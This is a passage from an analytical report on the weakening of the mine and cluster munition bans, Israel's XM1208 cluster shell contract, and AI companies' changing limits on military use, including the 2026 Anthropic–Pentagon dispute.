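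The list of cluster munition producers grew from 17 to 18 in 2026. Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026) explains that the Monitor added Ukraine after reviewing evidence that it had tested a rocket with a cluster warhead in 2019. The list is less informative than the signs of new production, which appeared in nine countries: China, India, Israel, Myanmar, North Korea, Poland, Romania, Russia and South Korea. The holdouts therefore include two members of the European Union, Poland and Romania. The Monitor also saw signs of current work on mines in India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea.

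The open trade in mines is now small. For mid-2024 to October 2025, Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor lists one government that announced transfers, the United States, and one that advertised mines for export, Iran. This count would not include secret sales. In the 1980s, by comparison, hundreds of thousands of Tecnovar's mines went abroad.

Casualties are a poor measure of either norm. Mines and unexploded ordnance caused 10 percent more casualties in 2025 than the year before, with at least 1,955 people killed and 4,930 injured, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026). But many of these casualties were caused by mines that armed groups had improvised or by explosives left from earlier fighting. Casualties from factory-made antipersonnel mines are more informative. They tripled between 2020 and 2024 to 1,540, the most since 2011. Ukraine, at war with Russia,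 had 927 of the 1,063 cluster munition casualties recorded in 2025, and neither country has joined the convention banning those weapons.

### American mines for a treaty member

The American moratorium on mine exports lasted until November 2024, when the Biden administration announced that it would send antipersonnel mines to Ukraine. It announced a second transfer in December. Abramson (2026) reports in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* that Washington called this a "limited exception" to its policy. The United States had broken only its own rule, but Ukraine, as a party to the Mine Ban Treaty, had promised never to acquire such mines.

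Until then, American practice had stayed close to what the treaty requires, except that the army kept its stocks of mines. Abramson notes that the United States had made no new antipersonnel mines, had used them in only one incident, in Afghanistan in 2002, and had paid more than any other country for mine clearance. In 2022, the Biden administration had adopted a more restrictive policy on their use.

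Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth rescinded that policy in a memo on December 2, 2025. American forces may now lay mines anywhere, and combatant commanders decide when and where to use "non-persistent" mines, which self-destruct. Alliant defended this kind in 1996, and the treaty bans it along with all the others. The *Washington Post* revealed the memo seventeen days later.

### Russia's neighbors leave

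In July 2025, Ukraine notified the other members that it was suspending the treaty's operation. They rejected this at their December meeting in Geneva, which Ukraine did not attend, and affirmed that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation". They asked Ukraine only to "further engage" with them. By then, the Monitor had found growing signs that Ukraine was using antipersonnel mines, though it could not determine the scale. It had also found social media posts suggesting that Ukrainian companies and individuals were making them. Mine Action Review, which assesses mine clearance, called Ukraine's use of mines a grave breach, according to Counter-IED Report's *Clearing the Mines 2025* (2025).

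Five of Russia's other neighbors legally withdrew from the Mine Ban Treaty. Ministers from Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended withdrawal in March 2025, and Finland's prime minister did the same in April. All five states gave notice between late June and August. The three Baltic states left in December, and Finland and Poland left early in 2026. All five governments gave Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine as their reason. According to Abramson, no other humanitarian disarmament treaty has lost so many members.

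Of the six NATO countries that border Russia, only Norway has stayed in the Mine Ban Treaty. It also chairs a working group on a possible fund to help members carry out their obligations. Norway's decision shows that a government can fear Russia and still keep its promise. However, its border with Russia is short and lies in the Arctic, so it may be easier to defend without mines than Finland's.

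Withdrawal soon led to plans for production. Finnish and Lithuanian officials told Reuters that their countries could begin making anti-personnel mines for themselves and for Ukraine once they had left the treaty, according to Counter-IED Report's *Finland and Lithuania set to produce anti-personnel mines*. In November 2026, Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* reported that Poland and Finland planned to make millions of mines. The Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, wants to be able to mine the country's borders within 48 hours of a threat. These countries destroyed their old stocks and must pay for new ones, but the cost has not deterred them. Leaving the treaty also allows Finland to supply Ukraine, though it does not change whether Ukraine may accept the mines.

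The remaining members responded mildly. Their final statement expressed "regret" and called the withdrawals a setback, while some delegations acknowledged the departing countries' security concerns. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that the text was too weak. European governments that want Finland and Poland to defend NATO's border had good reason to avoid a quarrel, but another country considering withdrawal could conclude that it would face few diplomatic consequences.

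### Cluster munitions on the move

Lithuania left the Convention on Cluster Munitions on March 6, 2025, the first country to do so. Vanuatu joined in September, bringing the membership back to 112. Lithuania's membership mattered more militarily because Lithuania, unlike Vanuatu, expects that it may have to fight.

Other countries have also supplied cluster munitions for the war in Ukraine. Russian forces used North Korean ones there in 2025, though nobody outside the two governments seems to know when they were delivered. The United States has supplied Ukraine with cluster munitions since 2023, and the State Department told Congress in August 2026 of a plan to send nearly 50,000 more. According to Handicap International, these American-made munitions would come from Türkiye, through private companies from Türkiye, the United States and Bulgaria.

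Bulgaria belongs to the convention, so it must punish any transfer of cluster munitions by people under its control. If a Bulgarian company moves the shells and the government does nothing, the members' clean record on transfers will be hard to defend. Greece, which has not joined, reportedly planned to send cluster munitions to Ukraine through the Czech Republic, also a member, but the Monitor could not confirm that it sent any.

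In December 2025 the United States voted for the first time against the yearly UN resolution supporting the convention. Russia was the only other country to vote against it. The resolution still passed with 138 votes, six fewer than in 2019, and 25 of the 138 came from governments that have not joined the convention.

### An Israeli manufacturer quits

In Israel, a cluster munition passed from a state company to a private one and back to a state company. Israel Military Industries, later IMI Systems, was among the largest producers, and one of its representatives claimed in 2004 that it had made more than 60 million M85 submunitions. Researchers from Norwegian People's Aid found that about 10 percent of the M85s Israel fired into Lebanon in 2006 had failed to explode, even though the M85 had a self-destruct feature and, according to the manufacturer, left dangerous duds less than 0.1 percent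 of the time.

The war damaged Israel's reputation, and IMI promised a weapon that would do less harm to civilians. According to The Intercept's *Pentagon Inks Massive $200 Million Deal to Buy Controversial Cluster Weapons* (2026), IMI's new artillery shell, the M999, releases nine submunitions that burst in the air, each with 1,200 pieces of tungsten. The M483A1, an American shell that Israel had used in Lebanon, released 88 submunitions.

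Fewer submunitions per shell means fewer duds on the ground. If one submunition in ten fails, a thousand of the old shells leave 8,800 duds and a thousand of the new ones leave 900. If the new shell meets its target of a 1 percent failure rate, a thousand leave at most 90. Stigma probably helped bring about this improvement, but it did not persuade Israel to give up the weapon. The M999 has fewer than ten submunitions, as the convention's exemption requires, but it fails the exemption's requirement that each submunition find and engage a single target, because its submunitions spray tungsten over an area.

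In November 2018, Elbit Systems bought IMI from the state. Stop Explosive Investments' *Elbit Systems says it will discontinue cluster munitions production* recounts that PAX, which had been watching the sale, advised investors in December to blacklist Elbit unless it stopped producing cluster munitions. HSBC and other financial institutions soon announced that they would sell their holdings. In January 2019, David Vaknin, an Elbit vice president, said that IMI would not continue "its prior activities with respect to cluster munitions".

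Vaknin added that the company would follow "applicable international conventions or US law". This did not clearly rule out the weapon, since the convention does not apply in Israel and American law permits it. But when PAX pressed Elbit, the company accepted that its new shell, the M999, fell under the ban. In October 2020 it wrote that it had ended production, sales and deliveries of the M999 and everything else the convention prohibits, according to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor.

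Elbit's refusal was more substantial than most of the exits investors had helped bring about. Textron and Singapore Technologies Engineering had few orders left, whereas Elbit gave up a new product, the M999 shell, which the US Army had just spent $2.5 million testing. Elbit could not count on a sale, though, and the Army spent nothing more on the shell over the next few years.

Stop Explosive Investments' *Elbit Systems confirms cluster munitions exit* concluded that the commercial arms industry now understood that cluster munitions had no place in modern arsenals, even where governments rejected the norm. That was a reasonable conclusion about commercial companies, but Israel had set up a state-owned arms company, Tomer, in 2018 without limiting its production of cluster munitions. The Monitor warned that the Israeli government itself had never promised to stop making them.

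### The Pentagon orders from Tomer

The US Army adopted the M999 as its new cluster shell and renamed it the XM1208. At the end of September 2025, it signed a contract with Tomer to produce the shell. HigherGov's *W15QKN25D0031*, a record drawn from federal contracting data, shows $210.5 million committed so far and a ceiling of $829.1 million. The Intercept reports that the initial work will take three years, and the Army can place further orders until September 2029.

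No other company bid on the Army's contract with Tomer. The Army used a "public interest" exception to competition rules, which Congress had recently loosened for contracts involving Israel, Ukraine and Taiwan. The database lists Israel as the place of work. The Intercept, which revealed the deal in February 2026, found no larger Pentagon purchase from an Israeli company in the 18 years of records it could search. Tomer's annual sales had been about $173 million, and it pays half its profit to the Israeli government.

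American companies' refusals to make cluster munitions had left the Pentagon without a domestic supplier. FCNL (2026), a Quaker lobbying group, said in a joint statement with other organizations that no American company had made them in a decade. Textron and Orbital ATK were among the last to do so. The Army bought abroad instead, but its contract may eventually bring production back to the United States. The contract pays for "tdp americanization", which probably means adapting the technical data package (the shell's drawings and specifications) for American factories. The Monitor also reports signs that the United States intends to produce cluster munitions again.

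Investors could not stop this because Tomer's only owner is the Israeli government, which profits from the contract and considers the weapon useful. A bank in a treaty country could refuse to serve Tomer, but with a customer paying $829 million, the company has little need for foreign loans.

The investors' demand was also too narrow to protect what they had won. They asked Elbit to stop, but Elbit could not promise anything on behalf of the state that had designed and once owned the product. The shell's design, its test results and its likely buyer's interest all outlasted Elbit's decision. Only Israel or the United States could have ended the program, by renouncing the weapon or refusing to pay for it, and PAX did not have the influence to make either government do so.

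Elbit may have returned to the work. A 2024 Army publication lists it as a production partner for the XM1208, a role that would contradict its pledge. Neither Elbit nor the Army answered the Intercept's questions about the listing. It could be out of date, or Elbit could have stopped selling the shell under its own name while still supplying parts or expertise.

Elbit's refusal may have delayed the weapon. Almost five years passed between its letter to PAX and the Army's contract, and moving a production line to another company takes time. But the Army could also wait, because in 2017 the Pentagon had allowed its forces to keep using old cluster munitions until they had enough safer ones. No source reports that the Army wanted the shells sooner and could not get them.

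Five members of Congress, led by Jacobs and Houlahan (2026), wrote to Hegseth in March to ask why the Pentagon had bought the shells, why it had not sought other bids, and how it had tested the failure rate. The Army had already told the Intercept that the shell met all its requirements, including the Pentagon's policy on cluster munitions. In that reply, the Army treated the failure rate as the main moral question. Human Rights Watch's *US* (2026) objects that the weapon still scatters explosives over a wide area where civilians may be, and says buying it weakens a stigma that has long benefited the United States.

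### How the norms have held up

One American administration restricted the use of mines in 2022, and the next removed the restriction with a memo. The export moratorium lasted longer, and five presidents left office with it intact before the sixth made an exception. Treaty membership has been more durable still. Of the 166 countries that belonged in late 2025, 161 remain, many of them after several changes of government. Governments can still change their minds after joining a treaty, but leaving it is slower and more public than changing a policy.

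The norms have influenced some outsiders, though seldom enough to make them disarm. UN News reports that only ten countries used cluster munitions in the convention's first fifteen years, but this does not prove restraint, because most armies were not at war in any given year. The XM1208 is better evidence of the norms' influence, because the Army is paying for fewer submunitions and more reliable fuses, which it would have little reason to do if nobody cared about duds. The Pentagon has accepted that unreliable cluster munitions are wrong, but not the campaigners' view that all cluster munitions are.

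Governments still use the norm to accuse each other. Israel and Cambodia have not joined the convention, but both protested when others allegedly used cluster munitions against them, which Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor (2025) counts as a sign of stigma. Space War's *Israel army says Iran using cluster munitions* (2026) reports that an Israeli military spokesman again accused Iran in March 2026. By then an Israeli state company had been under contract to make cluster munitions for five months. Israel would not make the accusation if it expected no one to care, so the stigma must still have some force. But a government gives up nothing by accusing an enemy, and the accusation shows little about how that government will treat its own arsenal.

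Some users of banned weapons have stopped making excuses. *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025* reports that Thailand appeared to admit firing cluster munitions in its 2025 border conflict with Cambodia (Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, 2025). Polish Prime Minister Donald Tusk talks openly about mining the border. Poland is hard to classify because it followed the Mine Ban Treaty's rules for leaving while rejecting what the treaty stands for. Ukraine's attempt to suspend the treaty is closer to an excuse, since a government indifferent to the ban would have laid the mines without looking for a legal justification.

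The mine ban has lost the most support where the military threat rose most. Norway is the only NATO country bordering Russia that has stayed in the ban. Lebanon joined within the last two years, even though Israel has recently attacked Hezbollah on its territory. Lebanon has lived with explosives left over from old wars for decades, and its government may doubt that mines would stop Israeli forces. Countries that have suffered from a weapon may see less use in it than countries that imagine it stopping an invasion.

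### Collapse or erosion

A good deal of evidence supports fears for the treaties. Mine Action Review considers the mine ban to be in the most serious trouble of its history. Brian Castner, a weapons investigator at Amnesty International who used to dispose of bombs for the US Air Force, told the Intercept that both conventions are "under threat". The countries that left are prosperous democracies, which campaigners could once present as examples. Other countries with a powerful neighbor can make the same argument as Finland, which says it needs mines against Russia.

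Tamar Gabelnick, who directs the Cluster Munition Coalition, defends the cluster munitions convention, saying it "keeps delivering results to affected communities". Its members have destroyed their declared stocks, and in 2025 they cleared or otherwise released 15 percent more land than the year before. Croatia declared itself free of mines in February 2026, 31 years after its war. None of this work depends on American or Russian approval, and the destroyed weapons cannot injure anyone even if the norm weakens.

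The cluster munitions convention has lost one member in sixteen years and has no confirmed breach, so it has not collapsed. The mine ban is in more danger, because a member at war appears to be breaking it and former members are preparing to make mines on a large scale. So far only Russia's neighbors have withdrawn. If a country that doesn't border Russia leaves, the withdrawals will be much harder to treat as a regional exception.

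New accessions offer limited reassurance. Tonga, Vanuatu and the Marshall Islands strengthen the principle that these weapons are unacceptable, but they probably never planned to use any. Finnemore and Sikkink's distinction between critical states and the rest also applies when states leave. The ban got much of its force from countries that gave up weapons they thought they might need, and some of those countries have now left it.

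The planned European mine factories may be easier for campaigners to influence than those in China or North Korea. A private manufacturer in Finland or Poland could lose foreign lenders, shareholders and parts suppliers because of Belgium's financing ban and the treaty's clause against assistance. Its government could avoid much of this problem by paying for the factory itself, as Israel can with Tomer.

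## What AI and robotics companies have refused to do since 2014

Makers of mines and cluster munitions knew what they were giving up, because armies had used both weapons for decades. AI and robotics companies have had to define their refusals around weapons that few armies owned, and they have set different limits. Clearpath Robotics, a small Canadian company, has repeated its refusal several times, while Google and OpenAI, which had much more to offer an army, have loosened theirs.

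### Pledges from 2014 to 2022

In August 2014 Clearpath, a 56-employee maker of unmanned vehicles, promised not to make "weaponized robots that remove humans from the loop". The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Company pledges it won't develop killer robots* (2014) reprints Clearpath's open letter and calls the pledge probably the first of its kind by any company. Clearpath defined a killer robot as a system in which no human makes the final decision to take a potentially lethal action. It kept its military customers, including the Canadian and American defense departments, and said it would continue to sell them autonomous systems for work such as logistics and reconnaissance. It spoke of giving up "potential future revenue" rather than an existing order.

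Some of Clearpath's reasons for refusing could stop applying as technology improves. For instance, it doubted that computers would be able to judge whether a target was legitimate in the foreseeable future. But it put more weight on its view that there was "no compelling justification" for the technology to exist at all, so its refusal is closer to categorical than conditional. In 2017, its co-founder Ryan Gariepy joined other founders in pressing the UN to act, according to Clearpath Robotics (2017).

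Google's refusal began with an existing contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage as part of finding targets. About 4,000 Google employees signed a petition demanding that the company never build "warfare technology", The Quint reports, and dozens resigned, according to Fortune (2018). Google decided to let the contract expire in 2019. Unlike most companies that renounced landmines, Google turned down work its customer still wanted. The contract was worth only a few million dollars, though, and Palantir, a data analysis company, took over the work. The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal* puts Palantir's Maven investment since then at $13 billion.

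In June 2018 Google published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for any other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". This was narrower than what the petition had asked for. Google said it would continue to work with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment and search and rescue. It is also debatable whether software that picks out vehicles in drone footage "directly" facilitates injury. The pledge was categorical in form, since greater accuracy would not have lifted it, but in the same document Google announced "a willingness to adapt our approach as we learn over time".

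A month later, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on technological risks, released its *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018). Signatories agree that machines should never make the decision to kill a person, and promise to "neither participate in nor support" the making, trading or use of weapons that do. They argue that nobody might be answerable for such a killing and that the weapons could set off an arms race. Better software would not remove either objection. The institute announced that more than 160 companies and organizations and 2,400 individuals had signed (Future of Life Institute, 2018).

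Many signatories of the 2018 Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge, such as University College London, had no weapons business to give up. Others, including Google DeepMind, its chief executive Demis Hassabis, and Elon Musk, had technology that armies would want. The pledge includes no way to check whether signatories keep it.

In October 2022 six robot makers, including Clearpath, Boston Dynamics and China's Unitree, promised not to arm their general-purpose robots or help others do so. *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized*, the letter published by ANYbotics, another signatory, covers remote-controlled weapons as well as autonomous ones, and in this respect goes further than the earlier pledges. But it applies only to the companies' "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" and their software, and the signatories said they were "not taking issue with existing technologies" that governments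 use for defense and law enforcement. They were responding to people who had mounted makeshift weapons on commercial robots, which they worried would damage public trust in their products.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots objected that the letter did not rule out working with armed forces (Fortune, 2022). The year before, the campaign had pointed out that Hyundai owns both Boston Dynamics and a subsidiary that develops unmanned weapons and tanks. A parent company can therefore sell armed machines while its best-known robot maker keeps its promise.

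### How OpenAI and Google loosened their policies

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, prohibited using its models for "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) revealed that the company had dropped "military and warfare" when it rewrote its policy. The new version still prohibited harming people, and gave developing or using weapons as an example.

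OpenAI said the rewrite made the policy clearer and that it wanted to take on some national security work. It was already helping DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, with tools to secure open-source software, and it told Verdict the old policy left unclear whether such work was allowed. That was a fair reason to permit cyber defense, but OpenAI could have added an exception and kept the general ban. Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety engineer, told the Intercept that the new wording put legality ahead of safety, since much of what armies do is lawful.

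In October 2024, OpenAI said it still barred weapons development and would review each proposed national security use (OpenAI, 2024). In July 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI each signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage", with applications that included "warfighting". The Intercept obtained the contract paperwork through a lawsuit.

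Google removed its pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025 (Fortune, 2025). In *Responsible AI*, Google said that AI had become a general-purpose technology, almost as common as mobile phones, and that there was a global competition to lead in it. It argued that democracies should win that competition and that companies sharing their values should help support national security. It promised to respect international law and to weigh benefits against risks. These are reasons to think that one company's refusal now achieves less, or harms its country more, but not that Google was wrong in 2018 to object to building weapons.

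Hassabis, one of the two executives who presented the change, had signed the 2018 pledge. The change did not conflict with the pledge, because a company can make weapons and still refuse to make autonomous ones. But Google no longer had its own policy ruling out autonomous weapons.

### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic had worked closely with the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, and by its own account was the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for any lawful purpose. On February 26 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused, writing in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the company would not allow Claude to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons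 (Amodei 2026).

He defined the weapons as ones that choose and attack targets automatically, with humans "out of the loop entirely". He didn't object to them on principle, and wrote that they might "prove critical for our national defense". But he argued that today's AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them and that the guardrails they would need don't yet exist. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

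This refusal is conditional, but Amodei did not specify what would satisfy the condition. The Pentagon's old rule on cluster munitions at least set a failure rate of 1 percent, while Amodei gave no error rate for autonomous weapons and did not say who would decide that the guardrails were good enough. The limit on surveillance is closer to a categorical refusal, because he called that use "incompatible with democratic values", and because a more capable model would make the problem worse.

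The Pentagon cut off Anthropic and labeled it a supply-chain risk, a label the company is fighting in court. By September 2026, the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work to other suppliers and expected to finish that month, according to *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026).

### What the contracts permit

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon a day after Amodei's statement. Google and xAI, Musk's AI company, also accepted the language Anthropic had rejected. Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon did too, according to *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026).

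| Company | Permitted uses | Limit on autonomous weapons | Who judges compliance | Kind of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (terms the Pentagon rejected) | Everything except two uses | None that are fully autonomous | Anthropic, through its contract and safeguards in the model | Conditional on reliability and guardrails |
| OpenAI | "All lawful purposes" | No directing them independently where law or policy requires human control | OpenAI monitors use, but the government sets the policy | Categorical in its public statement, conditional in the contract |
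| Google | "Any lawful government purpose" | "Should not be used for" them without appropriate human oversight | The government | Conditional and apparently unenforceable |
| xAI | "All lawful use" | None known | The government | None |

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists "no use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems" among the company's red lines. The contract clause OpenAI published is weaker because it forbids the model to "independently direct autonomous weapons" only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The prohibition therefore depends partly on the Pentagon's own policy.

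OpenAI replies that the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so a later change would not loosen it. Howard and Versweyveld (2026) argue in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* that this appears to be wrong, based on the published wording and long-standing American contract law. The clause gives a date for one Pentagon directive, but cites it for its rules on testing, in a separate sentence from the one about human control.

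The policy may also have changed already. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reports that a January 2026 Pentagon memo apparently dropped the requirement that operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Even that requirement did not clearly oblige a person to approve each strike.

OpenAI's technical safeguards are probably stronger than its contract. The Pentagon can reach the models only through the cloud, so it cannot install them on a drone. OpenAI also runs its own filters, keeps security-cleared staff involved, and can end the contract if the government breaks it. These arrangements give the company some view of how its models are used. However, a drone in radio contact with a data center could in principle get its targets from a model there, and OpenAI's filters or staff would have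 to detect that use.

Google's contract, signed in April 2026, has broader wording but less force. It mentions "target selection" but doesn't define "appropriate human oversight and control". Tom's Hardware reports that the contract gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions and requires it to help adjust its safety filters at the government's request. The Next Web reports that Google cannot see what users ask its models to do, because the classified networks are cut off from the internet. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Fortune that Google has to remove any filter that blocks something lawful the government wants to do.

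Google had just turned down more specific weapons work, withdrawing in February 2026 from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop technology that would let commanders direct drone swarms by voice. Google officially blamed a lack of resources, but Bloomberg found that an internal ethics review led to the withdrawal, according to The Next Web. The decision fits the distinction between custom work and general-purpose tools that Google had drawn in both its 2018 principles and its 2025 explanation. Google gave up a chance at a contract, but by hiding its reason it gave its competitors no example to follow. AAI had done much the same when it left the mine business but asked not to be listed among the companies renouncing it.

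Anthropic's limits would also have been hard for outsiders to check. They were in its contracts and in safeguards built into Claude, according to *Fortune* (2026). The company has published a "constitution" describing how Claude should behave, but told *Time* that the models it supplied to the military wouldn't necessarily be trained on it. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) concludes that the constraints that mattered in the dispute were contractual.

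### When a person approves the strike

All these limits allow a model to help choose targets if a person approves the attack. The model can search surveillance images and intercepted messages for possible targets, rank them, and propose which aircraft should strike each one and when. Because an officer then accepts or rejects the plan, the weapon is not autonomous, even though software did most of the targeting.

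American forces used Claude for much of this in 2026. Abiri cites several news reports that US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, used it during the strikes on Iran to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles. Claude ran inside Maven, the program that Palantir took over after Google let its contract expire. Hiebert, in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, adds that forces relied on it within hours of the Pentagon's ban on Anthropic, and that it was reportedly important in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. These accounts rest largely on unnamed officials, but Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, confirmed in March that his company was still using Claude.

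These reports don't show that the military did anything Anthropic had prohibited. In his statement, Amodei listed intelligence analysis and operational planning among the uses the company supported, and said it had never objected to a particular operation. The Google employees who protested against Maven in 2018 objected to a more limited military use than Anthropic permitted in 2026.

Critics think a refusal limited to fully autonomous weapons leaves out most of what matters. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies military technology, told the Intercept in 2024 that it would be "disingenuous" to help build the systems around a weapon while claiming to have no part in the weapon. Sophia Goodfriend, who studies AI in war, told Biddle that under the 2025 contracts, company engineers work closely with the Pentagon on surveillance, targeting and killing. For Abiri, whether AI should identify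 bombing targets at all is a question for legislatures and treaties.

A person's approval may also be a weak safeguard if the software proposes targets quickly. Suppose a model proposes 600 targets during a ten-hour shift and one officer must approve each one. The officer has a minute per target, which is hardly enough to read the evidence, let alone look for what the model missed. Anthropic's limit would allow this arrangement because a person still approves each target. To address the problem, a rule would have to specify how much time and information the officer needs, and none of the published terms does so.

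The limit still has some value because an officer can refuse to approve a strike, and others can hold that officer responsible for approving it. It is also easier to state than a limit within the planning of an attack, where the same model might summarize a weather report and then a list of targets. But a company that refuses only the last step still allows most of the work that leads to it.

### What employees could change

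Later protests have not repeated the Maven protest's success. In February 2026 more than 100 Google workers asked the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, for limits like Anthropic's, Fortune reports. In April more than 580 workers, including more than 20 directors and vice presidents, signed a letter urging Google to refuse all classified work because it could not monitor what happened on classified networks. Google announced its agreement a day later and told staff that it "proudly" works with the military.

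Nolan's interviews suggest why employees have lost influence. Layoffs have made tech workers easier to replace, and managers hope AI will replace more of them. A former employee who resigned over Maven said Google had since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder to organize. Refusing was also easier in 2018, when Google was giving up only a small contract. By 2026, its rivals had already accepted the Pentagon's terms, and Google had seen what happened to the one company that refused.

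Protest led OpenAI to change the surveillance terms of its February agreement, but not the clause on autonomous weapons. Employees objected to the agreement, customers boycotted ChatGPT, and the head of the robotics team quit. The chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic". On March 2 OpenAI announced new wording that bars deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with data bought from brokers. Surveillance threatens OpenAI's American customers, whereas the people most at risk from autonomous weapons mostly live elsewhere and can't put pressure on the company by canceling subscriptions.

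### The case for supplying the military

Palantir and Anduril, a maker of drones and other autonomous systems, built much of their business on military and intelligence work. Such companies would have to give up much of what they sell if they generally refused to help armies find or strike targets. The Pentagon and AI companies that once had stricter rules now also argue that companies should supply this work without setting their own limits.

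One argument against these refusals is that elected governments, not their suppliers, should decide how to fight. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, says the Pentagon must be able to use software "for all lawful purposes, in an unconstrained way". Amodei partly agrees, writing that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. But a company that declines to sell something does not stop a government from buying it elsewhere. And "lawful" is a weak limit where few laws apply. No treaty bans autonomous weapons, and Constantin points out that even the European Union's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

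OpenAI mainly argues that American forces need strong AI because their adversaries are adopting it. Hiebert gives evidence that China is doing so, citing a Georgetown University study of thousands of Chinese military procurement requests that found prototypes meant to identify and strike targets on land, at sea and in space. But Anthropic also wants democracies to have better military AI than their rivals, so this argument does not settle whether democracies need weapons that choose their own targets.

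A Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan that current language models are too large and slow to run on something like a drone. If that is right, the limits barely restrict the armed forces for now, and the dispute is mainly about what later models may do. The researcher worried that contracts for "all lawful purposes" would become normal before those models arrive. Start-ups are already trying to put AI directly into weapons, and Hiebert reports that the Pentagon's break with Anthropic has helped them.

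## How the Pentagon responded to Anthropic's limits

After Anthropic's refusal, the Pentagon turned to other AI companies and also declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. That label more often goes to firms suspected of ties to hostile governments, as Croxton (2026) notes in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*. President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also tried to cut the company off from every federal agency and military contractor. Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results.

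### From contract to ultimatum

Anthropic's limits caused little friction at first. American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and the terms for the Pentagon always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months and gave it a Top Secret clearance. Their July 2025 contract, worth up to $200 million, was to run for two years.

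Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of blocking a forbidden use, so it relied on the Pentagon to keep its word on these limits.

In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on weapons and surveillance. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. The order appeared in a memo section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". The Pentagon's purchasing rules therefore already worked against refusals seven weeks before Amodei's public statement.

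Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, stayed polite in their private negotiations, trading draft contract language by email from December to early March. Amodei said the limits were based on what Anthropic knew about how its models fail, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said he had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. Otherwise he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act, which would let the government compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, because one treats Claude as a danger to national security and the other treats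 it as essential.

Amodei refused on February 26. The next afternoon, Trump posted on social media telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

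Michael wrote a four-page risk memo afterwards, on March 2, the next business day, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. On March 4, the day Anthropic received its notice, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here." They did not reach a deal, and the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

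### What each order prohibited

The government issued four overlapping orders, and only the designation under a 2018 law has survived in court so far.

| Order | Whom it covered | What it prohibited | What the courts did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's post, February 27 | Federal agencies | Using any Anthropic technology | California court ruled against most of the agencies that had acted on it |
| Hegseth's post, February 27 | Every company doing business with the military | Any commercial dealings with Anthropic | California court found it unlawful |
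| Designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a law from 2010 | Contractors and subcontractors on Pentagon national security systems | Supplying Anthropic's products for those systems | California court set it aside on August 27 |
| Designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713, a law from 2018 | The Pentagon and its contractors | Building Claude into the Pentagon's information systems | Appeals court in Washington upheld it on September 25 |

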